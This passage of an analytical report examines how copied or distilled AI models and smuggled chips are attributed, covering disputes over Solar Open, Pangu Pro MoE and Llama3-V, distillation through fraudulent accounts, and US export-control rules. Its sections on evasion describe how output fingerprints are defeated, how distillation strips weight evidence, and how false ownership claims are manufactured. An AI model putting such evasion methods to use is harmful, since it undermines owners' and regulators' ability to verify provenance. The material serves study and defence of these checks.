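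These watermarks are for recognising AI-written text, and it is unclear how well they would expose distillation. Anthropic says its mark is sparse in factual passages and has a negligible effect on code, so a competitor that collected mostly code might pick up little of it. The length of the window made a large difference in the experiments, but the announcement does not give it. The mark carries no information about users, so it could at most show that a model had trained on Claude's text. Anthropic would need account records to find out who had collected it.

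Much less is known about marks in the weights and secret questions. A developer that uses them has good reason to say nothing.

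## Public disputes over where a model came from

In most public disputes over copied models, accusers have relied mainly on evidence other than planted marks, such as comparisons of downloaded weights, an odd skill that two models share, or their own account records. One of the best publicly documented disputes took place in South Korea, where in January 2026 a chief executive accused another company of copying a Chinese model and apologised within days.

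### Solar Open and GLM-4.5-Air

The South Korean government was funding five teams to build AI models that would not depend on American or Chinese companies. According to Lee's *Naver Admits Use of Chinese AI Technology in Korea's Sovereign AI Model*, the project had a budget of 1.46 trillion won, and the teams had to design and pre-train their models from scratch. The startup Upstage led one team, whose entry, Solar Open 100B, has 102.6 billion weights.

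On 1 January 2026 Ko Suk-hyun, chief executive of another startup, Sionic AI, wrote on LinkedIn that Solar was derived from GLM-4.5-Air, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled* reports that he based the claim on a 96.8% similarity between some of the two models' normalisation weights. These weights, often called LayerNorm weights, are learned factors. At set points in each layer, a language model rescales the numbers it is working on to a standard size and then multiplies each one by one of these factors.

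The factors Ko compared make up about 0.0004% of Solar's weights. There are 4,096 at each of two points in each of the model's 48 layers, or 393,216 in total. Upstage's chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, gave the same percentage, Digital Today reports, but he also said it showed that the other 99.9996% was completely different from other models. Ko's comparison could not show this, because it did not cover the rest of the weights. KoreaTechDesk misreported the figure, saying that only 0.0004% of Solar's weights matched the Chinese model's.

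Ko's measure was the more serious problem. Cosine similarity works well for most weights because they are scattered on both sides of zero. Normalisation factors usually start at 1.0 and stay mostly positive, so any two lists of them point in roughly the same direction. Take (0.9, 1.0, 1.1) and (1.1, 1.0, 0.9). One list rises and the other falls, yet

cosine = (0.9 × 1.1 + 1.0 × 1.0 + 1.1 × 0.9) / (0.9² + 1.0² + 1.1²) = 2.98 / 3.02 = 0.987

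Correlation first subtracts each list's own average, which leaves (−0.1, 0, 0.1) and (0.1, 0, −0.1), and then takes the cosine of what remains:

correlation = (−0.01 + 0 − 0.01) / (0.01 + 0 + 0.01) = −1

More generally, if two lists have the same average m, the same standard deviation s and a correlation of r, then

cosine = (m² + r × s²) / (m² + s²)

Even with no correlation, the cosine reaches 0.95 if the normalisation factors vary by about 23% around their average. A score near Ko's therefore mostly reflects how these factors behave and provides very little evidence about whether one model was derived from another.

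Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* retracted the company's argument and repeated the comparison with two controls: INTELLECT-3, a fine-tuned version of GLM-4.5-Air, and Microsoft's Phi-3.5-MoE, which has no known connection to Solar or GLM.

| Pair of models | Known relationship | Cosine | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM and INTELLECT-3 | Fine-tuned from GLM | 1.00 | 1.00 |
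| Solar and GLM | In dispute | 0.95 on average, 0.99 at most | 0.01 |
| Solar and Phi | None known | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| GLM and Phi | None known | 0.99 | 0.02 |

If Ko had tried his measure on Microsoft's Phi before posting, it would have wrongly indicated that Phi also derived from GLM. With lists of 4,096 numbers, chance alone moves the correlation by about 0.016 (1/√4096), so a correlation of 0.01 is indistinguishable from zero. Solar's layers also resembled GLM's layers at other depths almost as much as those at the same depth, which would be unexpected in a copy.

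Sionic AI's detailed figures are slightly inconsistent. In one table, the cosine across layers averages 0.95 with a standard deviation of 0.0012, but a single layer at 0.99 would push the standard deviation above 0.005. The conclusion still holds, because the correlation between Solar and GLM is within about 0.05 of zero in every version of the figures.

That result makes light fine-tuning of the kind that produced INTELLECT-3 very unlikely. It is weaker evidence against long further training, which could change the factors much more. Sionic AI itself concluded that normalisation weights cannot settle the question, and recommended HuRef and REEF, which examine far more of a model. HuRef would have been the safer choice because, in the test by Zeng and colleagues, REEF gave high scores to many pairs of unrelated models.

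### What cleared Upstage

On 2 January, Upstage's Kim held a public session for about 70 people from industry and government, with about 2,000 more watching online. Kim presented training logs and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. According to KoreaTechDesk, the logs showed the model's prediction error starting high and falling gradually while its benchmark scores rose.

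This is what training from random weights should look like. An untrained model assigns equal probability to every token in its vocabulary, so with Solar's 196,608 tokens its error (measured as a natural logarithm) should start near ln(196,608), or about 12.2. A model built on GLM's weights would normally start much lower, or improve much faster if its vocabulary was new. A company could in principle invent a log, but checkpoints are harder to dismiss because an examiner who has them can rerun them and check whether they produce the logged errors.

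Other arguments at the session were weaker. Kim said the two models shared about 80,000 tokens, or 41% of Solar's vocabulary, and that tokenizers in the same family usually overlap by more than 70%. The shared tokens make up about 53% of GLM's smaller vocabulary of 151,365, still below his benchmark. But a new vocabulary does not prove that a model's weights are new. Zhang (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Instant Review*, gave a small Qwen model a different tokenizer and trained it further while keeping its other weights, and the result was still a derived model.

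Ko's side had also pointed to similarities in structure and code. Upstage's *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026), dated three days after the session, gives an ordinary explanation for the structural similarities. Solar is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains many alternative blocks but uses only a few for each token. Upstage wrote that it had deliberately stayed close to the settings of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Zhipu's GLM-4.5, with 8 blocks chosen out of 128 plus one that is always on. Unlike GLM-4.5, Solar has no ordinary layers at the start. On the code, Kim said that Upstage had used parts of an openly licensed Hugging Face codebase to make the model easier to run, and had since corrected the licence wording.

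Ko apologised on 3 January, according to Asia Business Daily, and said he had gone public before cross-checking because the matter was nationally important. Venture Square's *Upstage's AI plagiarism controversy ends…K-AI ecosystem verification draws attention* dates the apology to 2 January. The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026) reports that ten outside specialists then reviewed the teams' technical reports and training logs for the government, and that the science ministry let Upstage through to the second round on 15 January.

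In the same round, developers found a real match between the vision encoder in a Naver Cloud model and the one in Alibaba's Qwen. A vision encoder turns images into numbers the language model can use. Lee gives a cosine of 99.51% and a correlation of 98.98%. The correlation stayed high even with the averages subtracted, as it had for INTELLECT-3, and Naver acknowledged that it had used the Qwen encoder. Naver argued that an encoder is like an optic nerve and that the "brain" was its own.

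The dispute had shifted from where the weights came from to whether the rules allowed them. The Korea Times reports that the encoders' licences were not an obstacle, but the ministry disqualified Naver because it had not trained the whole model from newly initialised weights. Naver accepted the decision.

### Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen

During the Solar dispute, Lim Sung-bin, a statistician at Korea University, called for tests based on variance and distributions instead of cosine similarity alone. An accusation made against Huawei half a year earlier had rested on a variance test, and it has been much harder to resolve than the Solar dispute.

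In July 2025 a group calling itself the Honest AGI Community published the paper by Yoon and colleagues. The paper lists six names and a shared email address but no institution, and Bin Adil and Aamir describe the group as anonymous. Huawei said it had trained its mixture-of-experts model, Pangu Pro MoE, itself. The group argued that Huawei had instead started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B and upcycled it into a larger model.

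Yoon and colleagues compared how the spread of the attention weights changed from layer to layer. The two models' curves had correlations of 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, averaging 0.927, while most other pairs had correlations of 0.3 to 0.7. They also showed that a Qwen model that Alibaba had openly upcycled kept a curve much like its parent's, so the method can detect this kind of derivation.

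The method avoids Ko's mistake by subtracting each curve's average first. This removes a shared level but not a shared trend, so the method is still open to a similar mistake. Each curve has only one value per layer, and the values tend to change smoothly with depth, so two curves may correlate strongly just because both rise. For example, the sequences (1, 2, 3, 4) and (2, 3, 5, 6) have a correlation of 0.99.

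The central question in the dispute is how often this happens between real models, and the accusers' own data give some cause for concern. Correlations within the Qwen family reach 0.9, close to 0.927, and at least some Qwen models differ in size and probably had separate training runs. A similar training recipe may be enough to produce a similar curve. The group's second line of evidence, the spread of weights in the feed-forward blocks, has even less support, because the paper compares the Pangu result with only one other pair of models.

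Later tests of the method gave mixed results. Chen and colleagues found that it gives high scores even to pairs of models with independent origins, while AWM and HuRef give the same pairs scores near zero. Zhang reports a near-perfect AUC of 0.995 for the method on LeaFBench, but notes that LeaFBench contains no upcycled models. In the test by Zeng and colleagues, the method detected eight of the ten upcycled models.

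Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, which developed Pangu, denied the accusation in July 2025. It said it had not built the model by further training another company's model, and that it had followed the licences for the open-source code it used. The accusers took down the repository containing their analysis. Bin Adil and Aamir write that no neutral party was able to reproduce the calculations. That seems too strong, because Huawei had published the weights and Zhang later used them.

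Zhang's method is better suited to the question than the original one. It takes the two models' embeddings for the tokens they share and finds the rotation that best turns one table into the other. If one model derives from the other, this rotation should be close to a simple reordering of dimensions, and if they are unrelated it should look random. With n dimensions and a closeness score of c, which can be at most n, the p-value is roughly bounded by

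p ≤ n! × e^(−c²/2)

The factor n! allows for every possible reordering. For the small Qwen model with the new tokenizer, n was 896 and c was 325.9, giving a bound of about 10⁻²⁰⁸⁰⁶. The exponent depends on assuming that unrelated models give a perfectly random rotation, but the margin is enormous.

Zhang included Pangu Pro MoE in a comparison of 25 models, and a 2026 revision of the paper still lists it under "models of unclear origin". No court, regulator or agreed examiner appears to have ruled on the model's origin. A published comparison using AWM, which identified all ten upcycled models in its own test, would take little effort and be informative. Training logs and early checkpoints like Upstage's could settle the question.

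The accusers also wrote that Huawei's technical report was potentially fabricated and that the model's main contributors were probably aware of misconduct. No weight test could support either claim, and even a certain match would not show who knew about any misconduct.

### Llama3-V and the ancient characters

The dispute over Llama3-V ended quickly because the accusers had better evidence than a similarity score. A group of students had released Llama3-V, a small model for interpreting images, as their own work. In June 2024 a user opened an issue on the GitHub page of MiniCPM, a family of models from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company ModelBest. The user alleged that the students had taken MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5 and pointed to closely matching code and configuration files.

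Matching code alone does not prove that a model's weights were copied, because developers may lawfully borrow code and train their own weights to run on it, as Upstage's use of the Hugging Face codebase shows. The decisive evidence against Llama3-V came from its behaviour. The MiniCPM team had trained its model to read rare ancient Chinese characters, using examples it had collected itself and not published. Llama3-V could read them too, and made many of the same mistakes.

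An independent developer would have had no access to the training examples, so the students' model was very unlikely to have the skill unless they had used MiniCPM's weights. The shared mistakes strengthen the case, because two independent models may both read a character correctly but have no common reason to misread it in the same way. The likelihood ratio must have been very high, although nobody seems to have calculated it.

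Zhang discusses this case alongside secret questions and answers that a developer plants in a model. Both kinds of evidence work in the same way, but the MiniCPM team had taught its model the characters as a skill, not as a way to detect copies. In forensic terms, the skill was a fingerprint that happened to be as distinctive as a watermark. Checking for it required only access to the model's outputs.

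The students took the model down, and two of them apologised publicly. The case counts as settled mainly because they withdrew the model, whereas the Pangu case remains unsettled despite a far more elaborate statistical argument.

### Distillation and account records

OpenAI and Anthropic have accused Chinese companies of distillation. Weight tests cannot detect distillation, so the accusers rely mainly on what they can observe about their customers.

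In January 2025 OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence of distillation and suspected DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose R1 model had just attracted worldwide attention. Bloomberg reported at the time that security researchers at Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, had noticed people they believed to be linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's service in autumn 2024. In February 2026 OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had worked around its access restrictions, including through third parties that hid where the requests came from.

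Anthropic gave more detail later that month in an announcement, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. It accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which many legitimate customers would exceed, so the case depends on the evidence linking the accounts to one another and to the companies.

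Anthropic said it made that link using internet addresses, data attached to the requests, shared infrastructure and, in some cases, observations by other companies. It said the request data led it to particular researchers at DeepSeek. It also reported that when it released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within a day.

These claims rest on a series of steps, much like those in the Sophgo case. Anthropic and OpenAI can be sure from their records that certain accounts sent certain requests. They have to use addresses and metadata to infer which company was behind the accounts, and this evidence can be strong but can also mislead if several customers share a reseller. The volume and pattern of the requests make it plausible that the company then trained a model on the answers, but any such training happened on computers that the accuser cannot see. Both accusers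 also compete with the accused. Anthropic's announcement gave totals and types of evidence but not the logs, so outsiders have to trust its account, much as they would an unpublished teardown.

DeepSeek has partly addressed that last link. In the peer-review exchange published with its R1 paper in *Nature* in September 2025, it said that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that the web pages used to train R1's base model contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model might have learned from them indirectly. This would explain some resemblance between the two companies' models without deliberate distillation, but not the accounts that hid who was using them. DeepSeek's reply also came before Anthropic's accusation, which concerned a different model and different records.

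An output test that found DeepSeek's answers similar to OpenAI's could not show which of these explanations is right, because the answers would be similar under either one. A radioactive watermark would help only a little more, since the marked text might also have come from the open web. An accuser would still need the account records to show that a company collected the answers itself, and the company's training data to show what it did with them.

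## Evasion and false accusation

The students who released Llama3-V did not remove MiniCPM's unusual reading skill from their model, so anyone could find it. Copiers who expect their work to be examined have good reason to hide such traces, and an accuser may have reason to fabricate them.

### Ordinary changes and deliberate evasion

Developers train models further, merge them and compress them to make them more useful, usually without caring whether a mark survives. An evader picks changes that destroy the evidence, and can try several and keep whichever works best. A test's average score on ordinary changes can therefore overstate its strength against evasion, which depends on the most damaging change an evader can find and carry out. LLMPrint, for example, did well on ordinary changes but failed completely against evaders who knew its prompts and word pairs.

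In their 2026 survey, Liu and colleagues recommend scoring evasion and false accusation separately. They add that a result on evasion means little unless the researchers state what the evader knows and can do. Yang and colleagues describe someone who copies a model and alters it to escape detection, but they tested only ordinary changes and assumed that the copier had no access to the owner's secret verification method.

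Evasion mostly weakens negative results. Suppose a test catches 95% of copies and wrongly flags 1% of unrelated models. A failure to match then has a likelihood ratio of 0.05 / 0.99, or about 0.05, which is strong evidence of innocence. If half of all copiers evade the test completely, it catches only 47.5% of copies, and the ratio for a failure to match rises to 0.525 / 0.99, or about 0.53, which is only weak evidence of innocence. Evasion weakens a match much less, lowering its ratio from 95 to about 48.

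Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025), in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, defeated ten recent schemes for proving ownership of a model, nine of them almost completely, while keeping the models useful. They tested only schemes that check a model's outputs and left those that examine its weights to later research.

### How designers have replied

The same team advises designers to use test questions that look like ordinary users' questions and planted answers that do not stand out in the model's probabilities. It also advises them not to require exact wording, and to ensure that finding one mark does not help anyone find the others.

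*iSeal* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme for cases where the suspect controls everything between the examiner's question and the reply. A registry draws a secret key and uses it to set up an encoder, a program that scrambles text. The owner trains the model to recover the original text from the scrambled version. A thief who has the model's weights still lacks the encoder. In a dispute, a judge sends the service a scrambled text and measures how closely the reply resembles the original, after an error-correcting code has repaired some of the damage. The judge uses a new text for each dispute, so exposing an old one should not help the next suspect.

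In its designers' tests, iSeal succeeded every time on 12 models against more than ten kinds of attack, while earlier schemes fell to 0% under some of these attacks. Xiong and colleagues calculate that the probability of two owners drawing the same key is 16⁻³², or about 3 × 10⁻³⁹. The scheme's false positive rate is a separate figure that depends on how often unrelated models give replies that resemble the hidden text.

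Other designers have begun to test whether an operator could pick out the examiner's questions from normal traffic. *SIF* (2026) did this for models that interpret images. The evidence is more encouraging for tests that read weights. In *SELF* (2025), researchers tried to disguise a derived model's origin and to make it resemble an unrelated model. Both attempts badly damaged the model and barely changed its score. But the researchers were attacking their own method, and an outsider might do better.

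### What survives distillation, resale and secrecy

Copiers can also put some kinds of evidence out of reach without attacking any mark.

| What the copier does | Evidence lost | Evidence that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Distils the model | Weight comparisons, marks in the weights and probably planted answers | Traces of a text watermark, account records, and training data if someone can obtain it |
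| Sells access to another company's service as its own | Weight comparisons, because the copier has no weights | Output tests, planted answers and the other company's account records |
| Runs a copied model but withholds the weights | Weight comparisons and marks in the weights | Output tests, planted answers and leaked or seized records |

Some researchers now design text watermarks to survive distillation. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) compared 100 trials of training models on marked text with 100 unmarked trials. Its mark separated the two groups better than the green-list watermark in every setting tested. The false positive rate also stayed within the limits given by the calculated p-values, although 100 unmarked trials are too few to check rates far below 1%.

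If an operator forwards the examiner's questions to another company's model, output tests should still identify that model unless the operator alters the replies. An operator may also lie about which model is answering. *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (Zhang, Li and Wang, June 2026) showed that a paid service can pass off a weaker model as a better one in the tests that users rely on. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) similarly argues that output tests can reveal unintentional changes to a provider's model, but that proving a model's identity is much harder when the provider is motivated to deceive.

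The geometry of a model's outputs is much harder to fake. Before a typical language model produces its next-word probabilities, it scales a list of d internal numbers to a fixed length, which places the list on a sphere. It then multiplies the list by a matrix that stretches and rotates the sphere into an ellipse in d dimensions. An examiner who knows a model's ellipse can reverse the stretching and check whether an output lands back on the sphere. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) compared four open models and found that outputs were closer to their own model's ellipse than to any other by several orders of magnitude. A single next-word prediction was enough to tell which of the four models had produced it.

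An imitator without the weights would have to work out the ellipse from the outputs, and the computing time for that grows with the sixth power of d. The researchers did this for a tiny model with d = 64. At d = 4,096, a common size for models with 7 or 8 billion weights, the calculation would take 64⁶, or about 69 billion, times as long. They cannot rule out that someone will find a faster method.

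This test suits a dispute over whether a service runs one particular model. It is much less useful for showing that one model was derived from another, because it can distinguish even the final version of the Olmo 2 model from the previous saved version. The service must also return detailed word probabilities, and the examiner needs the ellipse, which the owner of a private model would have to share.

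A company's refusal to hand over its weights is weak evidence that it copied anything. Xiong and colleagues point out that if an accusation were enough to obtain a company's weights, a rival could falsely accuse the company to steal its model.

### The dishonest accuser

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, asked whether an accuser could win a case against a developer who had copied nothing. In the schemes they studied, the accuser gives a judge test questions with expected answers. The judge puts them to the suspect model and finds copying if enough answers match. The questions are meant to be ones that only a copy would answer as expected, but a dishonest accuser can choose questions that unrelated models also answer that way.

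An accuser might create a false match by choosing tests on which unrelated models already agree. If every prompt were as predictable as "To be or not to", every competent language model would look like a copy. *FIT-Print* (Shao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) showed that the same trick works on image classifiers, using pictures that are unusually easy to classify. With one existing test, the average distance between unrelated models fell from 0.131 to 0.093. Genuine copies averaged 0.108, so the unrelated models appeared more similar than the copies. An accuser can also do this by accident, as Ko did with Solar.

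An accuser can also manufacture shared mistakes, which look more incriminating than shared correct answers. An image altered to mislead one classifier often misleads others trained separately. Liu, Zhang and their colleagues used altered images as false evidence against six ownership schemes, and succeeded against all of them at the threshold they considered most realistic. Against Amazon's Rekognition, a commercial image-analysis service, their evidence scored 68% on five of the schemes, whose thresholds ranged from 3% to 56%. The false claim also passed the sixth scheme, which uses a different kind of score.

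Producing the false evidence took less than 20 minutes on one graphics processor, not counting training the accuser's own models. The accuser's model could also be less accurate than the suspect's (75% versus 86% in one experiment). But the attack relied on the accuser having data similar to the suspect's training data, so models trained on rare or private data may be safer. All the models were image classifiers, so the success rates may not carry over to language models.

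Someone who copies a model may also falsely claim to be its original owner. Fingerprints are poorly suited to settling such disputes, because anyone with access to the model can find its natural traits and present them as proof of ownership. A watermark is better evidence, but the copier can add another. According to *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025), the dispute then depends on who can produce the unmarked original. The true owner has a version with neither mark. If the copier removes the second mark and presents the result as the original, it still contains the owner's mark.

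### Safeguards against false claims

Owners can guard against false claims by committing to their evidence before any dispute. The owner computes a short code from the model and its test questions and publishes it with a date. The code reveals neither the model nor the questions, but it stops matching if the owner changes either. This prevents an accuser from inventing questions after seeing the suspect model, and if two parties claim the same model, the earlier date wins. It helps only owners who register before anyone else has the model, and Liu, Zhang and their colleagues knew of no existing model with such a date in 2023. Their false claims also worked under this rule, because the accuser had prepared questions that would match models in general, including ones that did not yet exist.

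A judge can also fix one threshold before any claim arrives and apply it to all of them. To choose it, the judge trains some unrelated models, makes some copies and scores both groups. A threshold just above the unrelated models' scores catches most copies but makes false claims easy. A threshold at the lowest score of any known copy makes false claims harder but can miss a slightly altered copy. Even this stricter threshold prevented false claims under only one of the six schemes, and on two of the three datasets it did so by requiring a score of 100%, so a real copy that missed a single question would not be identified.

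A neutral examiner could test the accuser's questions on models known to be unrelated, and reject the claim if those models also match. Sionic AI used the same kind of control when it rechecked Ko's claim. But an accuser who makes repeated claims may learn enough about the examiner's models to prepare questions that produce a match with the suspect model and not with the examiner's. Liu, Zhang and their colleagues suggest limiting the number of claims or making them expensive.

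The examiner could instead write the questions. For fingerprints, the examiner can do this after a dispute arises. For planted answers, every owner would have to involve the examiner before releasing a model, although most would never need to prove anything. iSeal works this way, with a registry that chooses the key and the texts. Having the examiner write the questions would not help with two of the six schemes, whose evidence comes from the accuser's training data or from customers' queries. Cryptographic proof that the accuser followed the rules would have to cover the training of the whole model, which would take an extreme amount of computation.

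An innocent developer can train its model to resist altered images. In one test, this cut the false match from 94.3% to 32.5%, still above the 29% threshold of one scheme. The training also lowered the model's accuracy from 86.3% to 83.1%, and it takes 3 to 30 times as long as ordinary training.

FIT-Print defines a match as reproducing a target that the owner registers in advance, such as a logo reduced to a 16 by 16 grid of black and white squares. Without changing the model, the owner adjusts a set of test images until the model's responses to them reproduce the logo. A false accuser would need images that make other people's models reproduce the same logo, which is harder than finding images on which the models happen to agree.

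FIT-Print's threshold is 80 errors in the 256 squares, because an unrelated model that gets each square right with a probability of one half will make that few errors only about once in a billion tries. Its designers compared it with five other output-only tests on 48 copied models and 144 comparisons with unrelated ones. FIT-Print identified every copy and made no false matches, while the others wrongly matched between 4% and 40% of the unrelated models. Zero errors in 144 comparisons is compatible with a true false-match rate of about 2%, or more if the comparisons are not independent.

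The one-in-a-billion figure depends on the errors behaving like coin tosses, and they did not when the service returned only its top answer. In that setting, unrelated models got only 36.9% of the squares wrong on average with one version of FIT-Print. At that error rate, the same formula and threshold would give a false positive rate of about 3.5%, although the designers observed no false matches. They acknowledge that they have no formal proof that false claims will fail and that the trusted registry they need does not yet exist. They suggest that patent offices or AI regulators could run one. Most of their tests used small image classifiers, and the only text models they tested were GPT-2 and BERT, both several years old.

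### Why chips are different

In the chip cases, the alleged deception was mostly in the paperwork. A front company hides the customer's name, and a moved serial number makes a dummy server look real, but neither changes the die. Altering a die's layout would require new photomasks and a new production run, whereas anyone who holds a model's weights can edit them on a computer. An examiner also controls a chip once it is in the laboratory, while an online model stays under its operator's control throughout the test, and the operator can change its answers.

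False claims should also be harder to make about chips than about models. Kahng and Liu's dated commitment rules out ghost signatures in layouts. Even without one, a foundry's order records show when it received a design file, while model developers have no equivalent third party. But the records help only if the foundry shares them, and TSMC, which holds those in the Sophgo case, has its own liability to consider.

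## What export enforcement requires of an attribution

How much proof US officials need against a company depends on what they want to do to it. They can restrict its trade on reasonable suspicion and fine it without showing that it meant to break the rules, but they must prove a wilful violation to send its managers to prison. An attribution that justifies a trade restriction can therefore be far too weak to support a conviction.

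### Trade restrictions, fines and convictions

The Huawei and Sophgo cases involve the Entity List, which names organisations that need a licence to receive goods subject to US export controls. Under section 744.11 of the Export Administration Regulations, officials may add a company if specific and articulable facts give them reasonable cause to believe that it is involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved in them. A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, sometimes joined by the Treasury, adds a company by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one.

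A teardown combined with a foundry's order records can probably meet this standard. The reported match between Sophgo's order and the Ascend die is a specific fact, and officials did not need to trace the dies all the way to Huawei because risk is enough. A match between two models' weights could presumably also serve as a specific fact.

To impose a fine, BIS has to show that a violation is more likely than not, which means posterior odds above 1. A match with a likelihood ratio of 90 would easily meet that standard if one suspect in ten is guilty, but would fall just short if one in a hundred is.

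The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 caps the fine for each violation at twice the value of the transaction or somewhat more than $300,000, whichever is larger. BIS does not have to prove intent, although its penalty guidelines treat wilfulness and awareness as reasons for a larger fine.

What a seller knew often determines whether it needed a licence at all. Many of the provisions that extend US control to chips made abroad apply only if there is "knowledge" that a chip is going to a restricted party. The regulations define knowledge to include awareness of a high probability, and officials can infer that awareness from a company's deliberate avoidance of the facts. A teardown cannot show what the foundry had reason to believe when it shipped the die, so BIS needs the order file, the correspondence and evidence of any warning signs the foundry saw.

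A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant acted wilfully, which generally means knowing that the conduct was unlawful. The maximum penalty is 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million per violation. A match between dies does not show intent, so prosecutors rely on messages, payments and false paperwork, as in the server smuggling cases.

### A presumption instead of an attribution

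In January 2025, the month it listed Sophgo, BIS also issued its Foundry Due Diligence Rule, which requires foundries to presume that an advanced chip is restricted unless a party BIS trusts attests that it is not. A foundry can therefore need a licence even if it has not identified whose chip it is making.

BIS (2025) said that customers could misstate a chip's performance and that foundries often had no good way to check. Some contracts forbid the foundry from analysing the design file, and performance is hard to judge from the file anyway. When another company does the packaging, the foundry may not know what the final product contains. BIS also reported persistent attempts to evade the controls through intermediaries and shell companies.

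BIS's earlier safeguard was a warning sign for any product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory that AI processors use. BIS concluded that chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could still exceed the performance limits, so it based the new rule on the manufacturing process, which the foundry knows, and the number of transistors in the finished package, both of which companies can measure.

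The presumption covers logic chips made at 16/14 nm or below, or with non-planar transistors such as the fin-shaped ones in the Kirin 9030. A foundry or packaging company shipping such a chip must treat it as a data centre AI chip in export category 3A090.a. That category starts at a total processing performance of 4,800, or 1,600 if the chip's performance per unit of area is high enough. Total processing performance is twice the chip's trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second, times the length of each operation in bits. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800.

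BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, a correction published in February 2025, contains the full text of the presumption and the ways to overcome it.

| Whose word counts | What they must state | Who qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| The designer | The chip's performance falls outside 3A090.a | Designers that BIS has approved (33 at first) or that count as authorised |
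| The foundry | The transistor count is below the limit | A foundry that packages the chip itself, outside China, Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo |
| The packaging company | The transistor count is below the limit | One of 24 packagers on BIS's list |

BIS vets approved designers individually, and its list includes Nvidia, Apple and Qualcomm. Authorised designers are companies headquartered in Taiwan or in BIS's country groups A:1 and A:5, which include most US allies. Neither they nor their ultimate parents may be located in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, and they must agree to the reporting described below. A Chinese-owned designer cannot be approved or authorised.

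The transistor limit is 30 billion for the whole package. For packages without high-bandwidth memory, it rises to 35 billion for shipments in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. The text has no figure for 2028.

### Counting transistors

A foundry can estimate a chip's transistor count by multiplying the die area by the maximum number of transistors its process can fit into a square millimetre. Real chips are less dense, so the estimate can be far too high, but a chip whose estimate is under the limit certainly complies. For borderline chips, the foundry can count the transistors in the design file with standard software, if its contract allows it.

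TSMC's 7 nm process fits roughly 91 million transistors into a square millimetre at its densest. The limit of 30 billion therefore corresponds to about 330 mm² of silicon. The main die of the Ascend 910B measures 666 mm², so the estimate is

666 × 91 million ≈ 61 billion

This is twice the limit, which applies regardless of who placed the order. If the rule had been in force when Sophgo ordered its dies, TSMC would have needed either a licence or a design file showing less than half that many transistors, even if it had no reason to suspect Huawei. A die of 140 mm², the size of the Kirin 9030, would have about 13 billion transistors on the same process, well below the limit.

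The method is weaker against a customer who orders small dies for a larger product. BIS tried to deal with this by counting the transistors in the final package and accepting the count only from the foundry, a listed packager, or a customer that is an approved or authorised designer.

### What the foundry reports

Foundries must send BIS a quarterly report on the restricted or presumed-restricted chips they make for authorised designers, due 30 days after the quarter ends. Each report gives the designer's name, address and contact, the product names and model numbers, and the quantity sold.

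The foundry also has to complete a vetting form on the designer. It must state, for instance, whether the company lacks a website, whether its phone number and address are in different countries, and whether corporate filings contradict its claimed size. Other questions are whether any of the designer's managers also appear at blacklisted firms and whether any company in its corporate group is headquartered in an arms-embargoed country. If the foundry cannot explain a "yes", it must investigate further before going ahead.

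These reports could make a later attribution much faster. If a laboratory finds an unfamiliar die in a restricted product, BIS may already have the name of the company that ordered it and would not depend entirely on the foundry to search its files. But the reports leave out approved designers and may also leave out chips that pass the transistor-count test. Most of the questions on the form would also expose only a crude front company. Sophgo, a real chip designer with its own products, would probably have passed the questions about websites and phone numbers, though not the one about headquarters.

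### Doubts about the rule and the April 2026 extension

BIS wrote the presumption to work with the worldwide licence requirement in the AI Diffusion Rule, issued the same month. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* describes the two rules as working in tandem. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. Foundries' chips were still presumed to belong to a restricted category, but the announcement made it less certain which shipments in that category needed a licence.

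Companies were unsure for more than a year which parts of the AI Diffusion Rule still applied, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that BIS settled one question on 31 May 2026, with guidance that foreign subsidiaries of companies based in Macau or an arms-embargoed country still need a licence for advanced chips, wherever they operate. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore therefore faces the same requirement as its parent.

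BIS evidently considered the foundry presumption still in force, because in April 2026 it extended one of its deadlines. Any designer that met the criteria was to count as authorised only until 13 April 2026. After that, it would also have to apply for approval, and would keep its status for only 180 days after applying. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026), which took effect six days before the deadline, moved the date to 31 December 2026. BIS said that designers needed more time to apply and that it needed more time to process the applications.

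A designer that applies on 31 December 2026 would therefore keep its status until 29 June 2027. If BIS has not approved it by then, the foundry could no longer rely on the designer's performance figures.

### The November 2026 rule

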